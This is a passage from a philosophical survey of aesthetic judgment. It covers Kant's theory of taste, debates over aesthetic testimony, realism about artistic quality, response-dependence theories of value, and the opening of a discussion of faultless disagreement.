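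It avoids making everything beautiful, but it needs the further premise that the same objects produce the best proportion in everyone. Our shared ability to recognise objects does not establish that. All healthy adults can walk, but the pace they find most comfortable varies. Similarly, two readers may understand a poem equally well and still differ over whether its rhythm delights them.

Others, including Donald Crawford, look outside the deduction for the missing premise and argue that the right to demand agreement ultimately comes from morality. Kant does link morality closely to taste, though not in this argument. Guyer recommends giving up the attempt to prove the right in advance of experience and treating Kant's theory as a contribution to the psychology of taste. Experiments would then have to determine how similarly people's minds respond to the same objects. If the objection to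 the deduction is sound, as it seems to be, Guyer's proposal is the most natural way to keep the idea of free play, although it gives up the guarantee Kant wanted.

Kant also says very little about judging that something is *not* beautiful, and David Shier has argued that Kant's theory leaves no room for such judgments. Ginsborg suggests that we call a thing ugly when it lacks beauty we expected it to have. Alix Cohen proposes a "foul play" in which imagination and understanding hinder each other. An editor using Kant's theory would need an addition like these, since most of her judgments are rejections.

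### The antinomy of taste

Later in the book, Kant presents the problem as an antinomy, a pair of claims that seem true but appear to contradict each other. The first is that judgments of taste do not rest on concepts, because if they did, people could settle their disputes by proof. The second is that they do rest on concepts, because otherwise people could not quarrel about taste or claim that others should agree.

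Kant reconciles the claims that judgments of taste do and don't rest on concepts by giving "concept" a different meaning in each. These judgments don't rest on a *determinate* concept, one with criteria we could apply to a poem, but on an *indeterminate* one, the idea of a reality beyond the senses that underlies both us and the objects we perceive. We can't prove anything from this idea, because we can't know anything about that reality. But Kant thinks the idea can support a claim to everyone's agreement, because it is the same for everyone.

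This explains how people might reasonably argue about a poem without being able to prove anything, but it can't settle the argument. Two readers who disagree get no closer to finding out which of them is right by appealing to a reality that neither can know. Anyone who doubts that this reality exists will also want another explanation of what they are arguing about.

### The young poet

Kant's theory gives each person an authority over her own judgments that Hume's does not. Kant imagines a young poet who is convinced that his poem is beautiful, although the public and his friends disagree. He may revise it to win applause, but this doesn't change his mind about it. He abandons his opinion only later, of his own accord, when practice has sharpened his judgment. Kant calls this the autonomy of taste. Praise from a hundred people can't make a reader find a poem beautiful, just as a list of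 excellent ingredients can't make him enjoy a dish he has tasted and disliked.

Kant thinks experts cannot use rules to prove that a poem is beautiful. He says that if someone reads him a poem he dislikes and cites famous critics in its defence, he will stop his ears and assume that their rules are false or don't apply. Hume also lets pleasure overrule the critics' rules, but he means the pleasure of readers in general, whereas Kant lets a single reader reject a rule because of his own response.

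Kant still thought that poets should study the classics. He says taste needs examples of what people have admired longest, or it will become crude again. But a poet should follow Homer without imitating him, by learning from him how to draw on the same sources. Hume thought that long admiration helps to establish the standard of taste, whereas Kant treated long-admired works as practice for a young poet, who must judge even the classics for himself.

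### Aesthetic testimony

Kant thinks an unfavourable opinion can rightly make the poet look at his poem again, though it can't convince him that he was wrong. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, describes finding *Culture*, an album by the rap group Migos, repetitive and dull. A musically sensitive friend then tells him that he has missed a subtle groove. He now has a reason to listen again, but he won't simply adopt her opinion. This is puzzling, because if she is reliable enough to make him doubt his judgment, she seems reliable enough for him to adopt hers.

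In most of life, people defer to experts, as a patient does when she takes the pills her doctor prescribes without understanding the chemistry. In 1980 the British philosopher Richard Wollheim gave the name "acquaintance principle" to the idea that aesthetic judgments must instead rest on first-hand experience of the object, and that one person can pass them to another only within narrow limits. Robert Hopkins defends a version of this view, known as pessimism about aesthetic testimony. A pessimist can hold either that an expert's word never gives us knowledge of a work's merit, or that it does but some norm forbids us to rely on it.

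Jon Robson is more favourable to testimony. As Nguyen reports, Robson thinks the norm applies to what we assert and not to what we believe. It sounds wrong to announce that a film is superb when one has only read the reviews, but it may still be reasonable to believe it. People spend money on films and restaurants because critics recommend them, which gives Robson some support. A pessimist can answer, with Aaron Meskin, that a recommendation is only evidence of how likely we are to judge the film good once we see it, so people's choices of films don't settle the matter.

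Nguyen thinks the debate has conflated the demand to experience a work for ourselves with the demand to reach our own conclusion about it. *Autonomy and aesthetic valuing* (2024) describes these as the constraints that accounts of aesthetic valuing emphasise. Nguyen illustrates the difference with Kate and Brandon. Kate thinks hard about every film she sees, but she sometimes calls a Quentin Tarantino film clever without having seen it, because his others were. Brandon looks at every painting his museum audio guide mentions, and accepts its verdict only after seeing the qualities it describes. But he never looks for anything else, and never forms an opinion without a guide. Only Brandon follows the acquaintance principle, which requires first-hand experience, yet his life with art seems much poorer than Kate's.

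Brandon may even meet Kant's standard. Nguyen cites Keren Gorodeisky's reading, on which Kant requires only that a person feel the pleasure himself and grasp its merit, and a guide could lead him to both. Nguyen also wants people to investigate a work under their own direction.

He explains this by comparing appreciation to a game. A marathon runner tries to reach the finish line for the sake of the running, so taking a taxi would defeat the purpose. On Nguyen's engagement account, people likewise aim at correct judgments of art for the sake of the looking, comparing and rethinking this requires. The aim has to be sincere, because someone who didn't care about getting a poem right would have no reason to reread it closely. But most of the value is in the search. This also solves the puzzle about *Culture*. When his friend's opinion raises a doubt, Nguyen listens again, but if he adopted that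 opinion outright, he would stop listening.

Nguyen (2023), in *Art as a Shelter from Science*, adds that expert testimony about art is usable, but people avoid it because they have adopted social norms against it. For Kant, by contrast, judging for oneself is part of what a judgment of taste is, so no society could decide to drop that requirement.

Nguyen's comparison with games may be unnecessary. Someone who puts on a record wants to hear what is good in it. She can't do that by deferring to an expert, so she doesn't need a norm against deferring. This objection is compatible with Nguyen's main point, since it also places the value in appreciation and not in having the right opinion.

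Independent judgment can also help us find the right opinion. Nguyen describes an argument by Finnur Dellsén that scientists' consensus is valuable only if each scientist has reasoned independently within her own field. The same seems true of Hume's joint verdict. If ninety-nine critics adopt the opinion of one colleague, their agreement is worth no more than her opinion alone.

On Nguyen's account, our reluctance to defer to others about beauty doesn't imply that there are no facts about it, because a person can refuse to look up the solution to a puzzle that certainly has one. Sarah McGrath has argued that a similar reluctance to defer to moral experts challenges the belief in moral facts, and Nguyen notes that her argument would apply equally to art. He assumes that judgments of art have correct answers, and his account does not prove it. If they do, the reason for refusing help applies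 only to people who want to do the appreciating themselves. Nguyen says that an art historian tracing the spread of a style sometimes ought to accept other people's judgments, because she needs the answer for her work.

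## The view that quality belongs to the work itself

Nguyen assumes that judgments of art can be correct, and aesthetic realists think the work itself makes them correct. On their view, a poem is graceful or trite whether or not anyone notices. Hume and Kant both began with the pleasure of the person judging, but a realist regards that pleasure as a way of detecting a quality in the poem.

In *Aesthetic Properties as Powers*, Simoniti (2017) defines realism as the claim that things outside the mind have aesthetic properties, and that ascribing one is more than reporting an experience. He admits that most philosophers dismiss this position, but it has a good deal in its favor.

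### The case for realism

A vase is graceful because of its curves, and a poem is trite because of its phrases. Philosophers call the strict form of this dependence supervenience, meaning that two works alike in every relevant respect cannot differ in aesthetic quality. If a collector calls one vase graceful and an exact duplicate clumsy, she is wrong about at least one of them, though she could like only one without being mistaken. Non-realists can accept supervenience as a demand for consistency, but they must then explain why we demand consistency of people who, in their view, are only describing their reactions.

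Philosophers disagree about which facts about a work are relevant to its quality. Nick Zangwill holds that aesthetic properties necessarily depend on sensory ones, such as colours and sounds. In *Against Aesthetic/Sensory Dependence*, Benovsky (2016) objects that theories and proofs have aesthetic properties that don't depend on anything sensory. A novel's plot seems similar, since changing the typeface makes it no better or worse. Kendall Walton argues that the category of art a work belongs to is also relevant, even though nobody can identify it just by looking at the work.

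Realists can also point to what critics do. In *Aesthetic Concepts*, the British philosopher Frank Sibley (1959) describes how critics get other people to see what they have seen. A viewer of Bruegel's painting of the fall of Icarus may miss the tiny figure of Icarus, or may notice the ploughman but not that he and everyone else in the picture are ignoring the fall. A critic points these things out. She may also name the quality she wants the viewer to see, offer a metaphor, ask him to imagine one patch of yellow lighter and farther to the right, or simply gesture. If she succeeds, he sees the quality for himself. This doesn't prove that she has revealed anything, since advertisers change people's responses too. But she directs him to features he can check, and he may go on seeing the picture her way after he has forgotten who she was.

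Finally, some judgments seem as secure as facts of perception. In Simoniti's example, anyone who called a funeral cute, or the polar bear cub Knut sombre, would clearly be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) adds to Kant's contrast between wine and beauty that most readers could be mistaken about a poem, whereas it makes no sense to say that most palates are mistaken. This is evidence of how people think about beauty, but everyone could think this way and be wrong.

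### Whether the property explains anything

The sceptic can object that the property of grace seems to add nothing to the explanation of why the collector calls the vase graceful. Its curves cause her pleasure, and her pleasure leads her to use the word.

Simoniti replies by imagining the painter Robert Delaunay at work on his series of pictures of the church of Saint-Séverin. At first, the play of light in the aisles exhilarates him. The exhilaration mostly fades once he has to work calmly over several sessions, but he is still trying to paint the playfulness of the light. Similarly, a jaded Leonardo scholar may see more in the *Mona Lisa* than a tourist does, even if the tourist feels more in front of it.

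These cases count against the claim that an aesthetic judgment just reports a present feeling. A sceptic can still say that Delaunay is remembering what he felt or judging what other people would feel. Simoniti concludes that Delaunay perceives the scene's power to cause the feeling. On this view, the property is real but is defined by its effect on people.

Levinson has defended a stronger realism, on which aesthetic properties emerge from simpler ways that things appear, such as colour and texture. If a painting's colours really belong to it, the balance among them may too. Simoniti reports that Levinson admits this account may not extend to emotional qualities such as sombreness. It holds up best against the sceptic's question when applied to formal qualities such as balance and unity. Two viewers with opposite feelings about a painting can both see that moving one figure would unbalance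 it, and the arrangement of the figures explains why.

### Why no description guarantees grace

Sibley denied that anyone could list the features that produce quality, even if quality is in the work. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can tell that a painting uses pale blues or that a novel has many characters. Seeing that the painting is serene or the novel tightly knit takes taste, by which Sibley means an ability to notice things rather than a preference. He argued that no set of ordinary features is ever enough to establish a quality that takes taste to see.

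He compares words like "delicate" with other words that have no strict definition. There is no single thing that all intelligent people can do, but being good at chess can count only in favour of someone's intelligence, and a long enough list of such abilities puts it beyond doubt. An offer and an acceptance make a contract unless something such as fraud or duress voids it, so a lawyer who knows that nothing voids it knows there is a contract. Neither kind of reasoning can establish that something is delicate. A pale pink, lightly mottled, gently curving vase may be delicate or insipid, because virtually the same features go with both. Likewise, regular metre gives one poem strength and makes another monotonous.

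Sibley allowed that a description of a work can rule out some qualities. A picture of a few bars of very pale blue and grey on a pale fawn ground, for example, cannot be garish. But he didn't think a richer vocabulary would produce rules for proving that a work has a quality. Even if every shade had its own name, the shade that makes one picture delicate might spoil another.

This leaves trained perception as the only test, which looks suspicious because a group of friends could claim to perceive anything. Sibley replied that each kind of concept has its own method of checking. We count a figure's sides to check that it has fourteen, and we take a book into good light to check that it is red. He thought that demanding a proof that a vase is graceful is like expecting an art critic's gestures to show that a chess position is mate in ten. But nearly everyone who sees the book in good light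 agrees that it is red, whereas Sibley concedes that disputes over aesthetic terms sometimes go "helplessly unsettled".

*Deep versus shallow accounts of beauty* offers a better reply. It treats fine discrimination as the chief sign of acute perception, provided that other fine discriminators converge on the same distinctions. Eyesight tests for drivers rely on the same idea. One could give several editors twenty poems, ten of them with one word changed for the worse, and see whether the editors independently find the same damage. The friends would fail this test unless they could detect something. Passing would not prove that what the editors detect matters to a poem's value, just as the key in Hume's story didn't prove that iron spoils wine. Realism can survive without any other test if it is about qualities that several people can detect independently. A quality that no trained reader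 could perceive might exist, but nobody would have evidence for it.

### Beardsley's three criteria

A reader can see that a poem is graceful without judging it good. Sibley (2001), in *Aesthetic and Non‐Aesthetic*, therefore separates aesthetic judgments from verdicts, which are purely evaluative. The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley thought a few general criteria could support verdicts.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Beardsley's Aesthetics*, Beardsley compared judging a poem to judging a pudding or a machine. In his view, we ask whether the poem works, and neither the author's intentions nor a reader's emotions bear on the answer. He also held that if two people's experiences of the same work have incompatible characteristics, at least one of the experiences is illusory.

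Jovanović (2015), in *Consistency, Conversational Implicatures and the Generality of Critical Reasons*, sets out Beardsley's criteria of unity, complexity and the intensity of "regional qualities", which are qualities such as melancholy that belong to a whole passage or picture. On this account, more of any one of the three, with no loss of the other two, always makes a work better. Every other feature is "risky", because it may help one work and harm another.

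These criteria can clarify some arguments. If one reader calls a long novel rich and another calls it shapeless, both may be right, because a novel can have great complexity and little unity. But Beardsley's rule ranks one work above another only when it does better on at least one criterion and no worse on the others, so it can't rank a unified lyric against a sprawling epic. The list may also be too short. Beardsley took a work's value to be its capacity to cause aesthetic experience, and *Relevance and Generality in Aesthetic Evaluation* accepts this but argues that other features cause such experience too.

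Sibley objected that the parts of a work interact, often unpredictably, so even unity may fail to improve it. A monologue by a man losing his mind, for example, might be better if it is disjointed. Beardsley could answer that the monologue gains intensity as it loses unity, so his rule doesn't apply. He could say something similar about almost any counterexample, which protects the rule but makes it less useful to critics.

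### One passage in three stories

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) describes Sibley's later account as treating some properties as inherently positive, including grace, balance, dramatic intensity and comicality. Saying that a work is good because it is comical makes sense without further explanation, whereas saying that it is good because it contains many puns requires an account of what the puns achieve. Comicality is a merit only by default, since it can still make a particular work worse.

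Consider this passage:

> He locked the door and went down the steps. He came back and tried the door. It was locked. He went down the steps.

Its value depends on the story around it.

| Where the passage appears | Effect of the repetition | Merit or fault | What a critic has to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story about a man leaving home the day after his wife's funeral | Moving | Merit | How the repetition moves us: it shows that he can't bring himself to go |
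| A thriller in which every character does everything twice | Monotonous | Fault | How it bores us: we expect it by now, and nothing depends on the door |
| A farce in which the same widower is about to miss his taxi | Moving | Fault | Why a moving passage does harm here: it kills the joke |

Repetition has no default value, so a critic always has to connect it with a quality that has one. Jovanović, following Oliver Conolly and Bashshar Haydar, calls this a linking explanation. Being moving is a merit by default, so on Sibley's account "it is moving" is a complete reason for praise. A critic needs a reversing explanation only when she counts that quality as a fault. The case is compatible with supervenience, because the three stories differ even though the passage is the same.

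It is less clear what makes something a merit by default if it can be a fault in an actual work. George Dickie suggested that a work with such a merit and no other evaluative property would be good to that extent. Jovanović answers that hardly any such works exist. Anna Bergqvist, in *Why Sibley is Not a Generalist After All* (2010), questions whether Sibley believed in general reasons at all. Jovanović proposes instead that calling a story moving implies approval, which the speaker can cancel, and that we hear the approval because moving stories have so often been good. If she is right, the defaults partly reflect readers' experience of earlier works. That weakens the claim that merit is wholly in the story, but the story may still be moving in its own right.

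### Experts who go on disagreeing

If quality belongs to the work itself, trained critics should see it, yet some of them disagree all their lives. A realist can partly explain this disagreement with Sibley's distinction between aesthetic judgments and verdicts. Two critics may agree that a poem is ornate and melancholy (aesthetic judgments) but disagree about how good that makes it (a verdict).

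It is harder to explain why one critic calls a watercolour delicate and another calls it insipid. The same ordinary features go with both words, so a sceptic can say that the critics see the same thing and only one of them approves. The sceptic can say the same of people who disagree over whether a reader is delicate or fussy. *Normativity and Thick Aesthetic Concepts* (2016) reports that Sibley later recognised that some terms add an evaluation to the property they name. If "insipid" is one of them, the critics might agree on what the watercolour is like and still disagree about whether to call it insipid.

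*Aesthetic Judgment* accepts that there may be no right answer when we compare two very different works, but holds that there is one in many other cases. Lasting disagreement among well-qualified critics is strong evidence against the realist view that every pair of works has a true order. It is much weaker evidence against a realist view that Milton is better than Ogilby but that there is no right answer about whether *Paradise Lost* is better than a Bach fugue.

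### Being in the work and being computable from it

Supervenience implies that a complete description of a work, including any relevant facts about its origin, fixes its quality. So if one vase is graceful, anything with the same complete description is graceful too. This differs from the kind of guarantee Sibley said was impossible, because it covers only exact duplicates, and somebody had to look at the first vase to discover that its description went with grace. Sibley thought that even a slight change might make all the difference, and a hundred-word poem has about a million variants that differ from it by a single word, if any of ten thousand words could fill each place.

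Some philosophers have looked for principles weaker than a guarantee of quality. Stephen Davies proposes principles for particular types of art, such as Italian Renaissance paintings or Hollywood Westerns. John Bender proposes only that works with certain properties tend to be better for them. *The Concept of the Aesthetic* objects that Davies gives no reason to think his principles are free of exceptions. Against Bender, it objects that a critic who calls a novel "almost certainly good" sounds as if she hasn't read it. That objection would not matter to a publisher with too many manuscripts to read or a developer fitting a reward model, because they only need a prediction.

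They are in much the same position as a man Sibley imagines, who has no taste but learns from observation and clever guessing to say the right things about pictures. He is often right, but a small change in a picture could ruin his calculations. If someone told him a clumsy vase was delicate and made up a reason, he couldn't detect the deception.

The encyclopedia adds that a principle drawn from observed cases can be no sounder than the observations. However, averaging many observations reduces random error, though it can't remove an error that all the observers share. A program that predicted critics' verdicts perfectly might therefore have learned a prejudice they share, so its success wouldn't prove that quality is in the poems. A program's failure to predict the verdicts wouldn't prove that quality lies elsewhere, because quality could depend entirely on a poem's words without following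 any pattern that a program could learn from other poems.

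## The view that quality is a power to affect certain judges

A poem that nobody has read might still be good, because it would please certain readers if they read it. In the same way, a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, because it would break if somebody did. Simoniti had this kind of property in mind when he described Delaunay as perceiving the light's power to exhilarate. Philosophers call such a property response-dependent, a term Mark Johnston introduced in 1989. In *Response-Dependence*, Yates (2008) describes the view as a "qualified realism", in which things really have these powers, but the powers depend on what people are like.

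Applied to works of art, the view has a general form:

x is good if and only if x is disposed to produce response R in subjects S under conditions C.

If this is right, there is ground truth in the strict sense even about the burned poem, because the fact concerns what certain readers would feel. But the schema doesn't rank Milton above Ogilby until somebody specifies R, S and C, and different choices give very different theories.

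### From red apples to beautiful paintings

Like Hume, modern defenders of the view usually start with colour. An apple is red because it is disposed to look red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. It stays red in the dark, and a colour-blind person can be wrong about it. In *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, King shows how one might get from colour to beauty in small steps. A drink is bitter if it tastes bitter to normal people in normal conditions. A dish is delicious if it gives such people pleasure when they eat it, a joke is funny if it amuses them, and a painting is beautiful if they enjoy looking at it.

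King thinks this view runs into trouble when we move from bitterness to deliciousness. We can describe the conditions for tasting bitterness in physical terms, such as having no toothpaste on the tongue. But a good judge of cooking seems to need discernment as well as a healthy tongue, and discernment is hard to define without already assuming that some judgments of food are better than others. It would be astonishing if a great many normal people in normal conditions were wrong about which things are red, but not if they were wrong about which paintings are beautiful.

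The analogy has another weakness, which Millgram raises about moral values in *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint*. A coat of green paint between a red object and the viewer changes the object's colour. It is hard to see what would do the same for goodness. A great actor's voice might make a dull poem delightful to everyone who hears it, but most people would credit the actor, not the poem.

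These differences do less damage than they seem to, because the theory doesn't need beauty to be very much like colour. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), a symposium on values in general, Michael Smith says that David Lewis is right not to rest his case on a tight analogy. Colour shows that a property can belong to a thing and still depend on us, but a theory of artistic quality must justify its own choices of S, C and R.

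### Whose response counts

*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Lewis then asks, among other questions, who "we" are. Susan Wolf's example shows why the answer matters. Most people apparently like Dan Brown's thriller *The Da Vinci Code* better than George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, though Wolf takes *Middlemarch* to be the better novel.

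Some philosophers let the relevant judges vary instead of choosing the general public or a single group of experts. *Aesthetic Hedonism* defends the view that a work's value derives from the responses of its intended audience. Because culture shapes those responses, two otherwise identical objects can differ in value if their intended audiences come from different cultures. Alan Goldman appeals to ideal critics, who are well informed, unbiased and sensitive, but he allows for different kinds of taste among them. On his view, a speaker who calls a novel good claims that it would please ideal critics who share her kind of taste.

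| Whose pleasure makes a novel good | Which novel is better | When a judge is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive now, reading as they usually do | *The Da Vinci Code*, if Wolf is right about what people like | She is wrong about what most readers enjoy |
| The audience the author wrote for | Whichever pleases its own audience more | She goes by the response of some other audience |
| Trained critics, reading carefully | Probably *Middlemarch* | Her verdict differs from theirs |
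| The speaker, if she were better informed and read both carefully | It varies from speaker to speaker | She would change her mind if she knew more or read better |
| Ideal critics who share the speaker's kind of taste | It may vary from one kind of taste to another | Ignorance, bias or inattention has led her away from what her own kind of taste would favour |

On the view in the first row, a professor who insists that *Middlemarch* is better has made the same sort of mistake as someone who misreads an opinion poll. That is hard to believe, which is the main reason most theorists idealise the judges. Goldman's version gives a good account of the two critics who look at the same watercolour, one calling it delicate and the other insipid. Each can be right relative to his own kind of taste, but either could still be wrong if he had barely glanced at the picture.

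Whichever group a theorist chooses, its members may disagree. In *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, Vallentyne (1995) considers theories on which an act is wrong only if every judge of the chosen kind would disapprove of it. An act that divides the judges is then neither permissible nor impermissible. Likewise, a poem that divides trained critics would be neither good nor bad. Vallentyne thinks a small middle category is acceptable but a large one makes the theory implausible. A theorist could require only a majority of critics, but would then have to explain why 51% is enough to make a poem good.

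### When tastes change

Suppose that in a hundred years the best-trained readers prefer Ogilby to Milton. If S means whoever the trained readers are at the time, Ogilby will have become the better poet, though his poems will be the same. If S means trained readers as they are today, Milton will still be better, and the future readers will be wrong. Philosophers call this second choice rigidification, because it holds the group of judges fixed even when we talk about other times or imaginary situations.

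The case for rigidification is clearest in ethics. As Yates reports, Simon Blackburn argued that if everyone came to think it permissible to mistreat animals, "it just means that everyone has deteriorated". A theory that lets S change with public opinion implies that the mistreatment would become permissible. Lewis admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different.

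Peter Railton objects that rigidification forces us to judge everyone by our own responses. He imagines future people who reproduce by cloning and no longer care about biological kinship. One of them, Ed, shares a taxi with a stranger named Bill and with Ethan, the man he was cloned from. Neither Ed nor Ethan knows they are related, and Ed would get more out of talking to Bill. Railton expects us to admit that talking to Bill would be better from Ed's point of view, even though we may feel that he ought to talk to his kinsman. He concludes that "good" is more like "bitter" than "red", since we readily accept that what is bitter for one person may be sweet for another.

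Rigidification may also turn the theory into the realism it was meant to replace. Vallentyne compares it to defining water as whatever has the same chemical structure as the clear stuff we drink and see in rivers. The definition mentions drinking, but it picks out H2O, which would still be water if nobody drank it. If today's trained readers respond to unity of design and control of verse, then a rigidified theory uses those readers to pick out unity and control. Quality is then those features and has no necessary connection with anyone's pleasure.

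If each generation rigidifies on itself, defining "good" by its own actual responses, readers in 1757 and readers today would mean different things by the word. They couldn't disagree about Homer even when one group praised him and the other did not. Sean Holland made this objection about moral terms. Mark LeBar replied that if the psychological difference between two groups justifies their different judgments, insisting on our own responses is chauvinism, and otherwise the other group's judgments needn't worry us.

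For taste, a theorist can often get the right result without rigidifying. A joke about telegrams that no longer amuses anyone may have stopped being funny, and letting S change over time allows for that. But if future readers lost the ability to follow a long sentence, we would say that Milton's poetry had kept its merit. A theorist can get this result by requiring S to be people who can follow the poetry, whatever century they live in. Vallentyne argues similarly about morals that partly idealising the judges reduces the problem of depraved responses, and that the property still depends on responses as long as the judges' actual dispositions make some difference. Requiring that S can follow the poetry doesn't help if future readers understand Milton perfectly and are bored by him. The theorist then has to choose between rigidifying and accepting that the poetry has lost its merit.

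### Conditions that do some work

A theory that sets no conditions on how a work is experienced could not explain how anyone overrates a book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Beardsley noticed this problem in his own theory, which ties a work's value to its capacity to gratify. A reader can get less gratification from a novel than it is able to give, but not more. If a drunk man is enraptured by a bad poem, the poem must have had the capacity to enrapture him. Beardsley therefore added that the gratification counts only when someone experiences the work "correctly and completely".

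If "correctly" means in whatever way the poem's quality requires, the theory is true but empty, because we could define any property this way. Vallentyne's example is defining a square as a thing that perfect squareness-detectors would perceive as square, and nobody thinks that squareness depends on us. A realist about poems could accept this version of the theory without giving anything up. It also allows that judges can be wrong but gives us no way to tell when they are.

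Suppose instead that "correctly" means that the reader knows the language, has read many poems of the same kind, and reads this one twice when sober and rested. We can check whether a reader meets these conditions, so the theory now makes a claim that could be false. But readers who meet them might still enjoy a poem for a bad reason, such as being friends with the poet. A theorist will want to rule that out too, and then the next bad reason, and may be tempted to end the list with "and so on for anything else that distorts judgment", which would make the theory partly empty again.

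### Making a work good and detecting that it is

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Either way, an act is pious if and only if the gods love it. The British philosopher Crispin Wright used this contrast to separate two roles that judges might play. People with normal eyesight in good light can tell which things are square, but their judgments only reflect a shape the things already have. Their judgments about red may instead determine which things count as red.

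The same choice arises for *Middlemarch*. The best critics may be detecting its quality, or their response may be what makes it good. Perfect agreement among critics would not show which is true, since we would expect it either way.

Wright proposed specifying the subjects and conditions in a way that isn't empty, and then asking whether people could still know the "if and only if" statement just by understanding the words. If they could, there is a case for thinking that the judges determine the property. Yates explains that shape fails this test, because we can understand "square" perfectly well and still need experience to learn that square things look square to ordinary people in good light. "Good novel" seems to fail as well. Someone can understand the words and still wonder whether sober adults who have read five hundred novels, and who read a novel twice before judging it, would enjoy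 the good ones most.

This favours detection, but not decisively. Yates distinguishes the concept of a property from the property itself. People learned by investigation that water is H2O, and they might similarly discover that a novel's goodness is its power to please certain readers, even though nobody could work this out from the meaning of "good".

Johnston, who had once defended a dispositional theory of colour, later raised a different difficulty, known as the missing explanation argument. We ordinarily think that an apple is disposed to look red because it is red. But if being red is the same thing as being disposed to look red, that explanation is as empty as "it is disposed to look red because it is disposed to look red". Likewise, if being good is the same thing as being disposed to please careful readers, it is empty to say that *Middlemarch* pleases them because it is good.

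Peter Menzies and Philip Pettit replied that there are two things to explain. One is why the apple is disposed to look red, which its surface explains. The other is why it looked red on a particular occasion. Mentioning the disposition is informative here because a red lamp might have been responsible instead. Likewise, if a woman enjoyed *Middlemarch* because it has the power to please careful readers, she didn't enjoy it merely because she was on holiday. Yates questions whether a disposition can cause the response that defines it. If it can't, we may be projecting response-dependent qualities onto works instead of detecting them.

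### Whether the work deserves the response

Even if these replies succeed, having the power to please doesn't seem to be the same as deserving to please. King imagines an artwork that wins its audience's appreciation by flattering them. A theorist who defines quality as the power to win appreciation could deny that the work is good, but then the definition is wrong. Otherwise, the theorist must accept that the work is good because it flatters, and more flattery would presumably make it better.

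King lists Eric Watkins and James Shelley among the philosophers who object to the standard dispositional theory. Shelley has also argued against the idea that aesthetic value consists in giving pleasure. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the argument, a reader who underrates *Middlemarch* has a reason to read it better because she is missing pleasure, but a reader who overrates *The Da Vinci Code* gets extra pleasure from her mistake. If pleasure were all we wanted from novels, the second reader would have a reason to stay mistaken, but most of us want to judge a book correctly even when we would enjoy it more by misjudging it.

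Many defenders of response-dependence have therefore changed R from pleasure to *merited* pleasure. The change owes a good deal to John McDowell and David Wiggins, who were writing mainly about moral value. Cuneo (2001), in *Are Moral Qualities Response-dependent?*, summarises McDowell's proposal that moral qualities are dispositions to elicit merited responses in appropriate agents. King calls such theories fittingness theories. A painting is beautiful if it is fitting to take pleasure in it, just as a person is admirable if it is fitting to admire her. Fear of a tyrant may be an excellent reason to try to admire him, but it is the wrong kind of reason, as is flattery, because it doesn't make him admirable.

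A merited-response theory allows for more mistakes than a purely dispositional one. Every trained critic could be wrong to enjoy a work, because the work might not deserve it. A critic could also be wrong to feel nothing about a work that deserved delight.

The theory is now circular, because it uses one evaluative word, "merited", to explain another, "good". Wiggins accepted this because he wanted to show how value and feeling depend on each other, not to define either in neutral terms. *McDowell, Williams, and Intuitionism* describes a "no-priority" view of this sort, on which neither the value nor the response comes first. But many people were attracted to response-dependence because they hoped it would explain beauty by facts about psychology. López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, finds a similar tension in McDowell, who was answering J. L. Mackie's argument that objective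 values would be too strange to exist. McDowell can be read either as holding that values are real, without answering Mackie, or as answering Mackie in a way that leaves the reality of values in doubt.

The best reply to the objection about desert is that a work's more basic features help explain why it deserves to please, so neither its disposition to please nor its merit has to explain this on its own. King notes that defenders of fittingness theories, including T. M. Scanlon, appeal to such features. The structure and characters of *Middlemarch*, for example, explain both why it is good and why it deserves to please. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism* draws a related distinction between an act's being right, which may depend on our responses, and the features that make it right, which do not. A critic who is asked why a novel deserves admiration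 can therefore talk about its characters, as critics do, without mentioning anyone's dispositions.

This helps the merited version considerably. It helps a theorist who wants only dispositions less, because flattery is also a basic feature and explains the audience's pleasure just as well as good characters would. He could answer that pleasure counts only if it lasts after the reader learns what caused it. Someone who learns that a poem charmed her by praising her town may well enjoy it less, whereas learning how Eliot builds a character usually doesn't reduce a reader's enjoyment. This condition would exclude many of the embarrassing cases without covertly appealing to merit, but not the reader who knows she is being flattered and enjoys it anyway. To say that she is mistaken, the theorist needs either a different group of judges or the idea of merit.

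King raises a last problem for both versions. We value some works because they are insightful or change how we see things. Someone who leaves a French new wave film may find that ordinary objects seem full of significance. But her new way of seeing is directed at the street outside, and a response-dependence theorist needs responses directed at the work. Without that restriction, a pill would be red if swallowing it made things look red. The viewer can also appreciate the film itself for what it has given her, but this seems too much like admiring someone because admiring them is beneficial. King suggests limiting response-dependence to the qualities it suits, such as being sublime, and explaining the value of insight in some other way.

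## Relativism and disagreements in which nobody is wrong

On Goldman's version of response-dependence, two readers with different kinds of taste can both be right about a novel. It is then hard to say what they disagree about. Suppose that Ann and Ben have both read a novel twice, attentively and in a good mood. Ann says, "The ending is moving", and Ben says, "No, it isn't". Three claims about this exchange look plausible:

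1. Ann and Ben disagree, because Ben denies what Ann asserts.
2. Neither of them is mistaken.
3. Contradictory claims cannot both be true.

These claims conflict. If Ben contradicts Ann, at least one of them has said something untrue about the ending, and that seems to be a mistake. Philosophers call a disagreement in which neither party is mistaken a faultless disagreement, and they argue about whether there are any. Hume's blameless differences raise this problem only when one reader denies what another says about a book, not when one merely prefers Ovid and the other Tacitus.

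Most of the research concerns the words "tasty" and "fun", which linguists call predicates of personal taste. Kneer (2021), in *Predicates of personal taste*, observes that "The salad is delicious but I don't like it" sounds wrong. But readers can admire a novel they don't like, so the results may not carry over to novels.

### Contextualism

A contextualist thinks that "The ending is moving" is incomplete in the same way as "The chemist's is on the left". The shop is on somebody's left, normally the speaker's. Similarly, an ending is moving by somebody's taste, and the situation in which a person speaks determines whose. In the simplest version it is the speaker's own:

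Ann's sentence is true if and only if the ending is moving by Ann's taste.

Ben's sentence is true if and only if the ending is not moving by Ben's taste.

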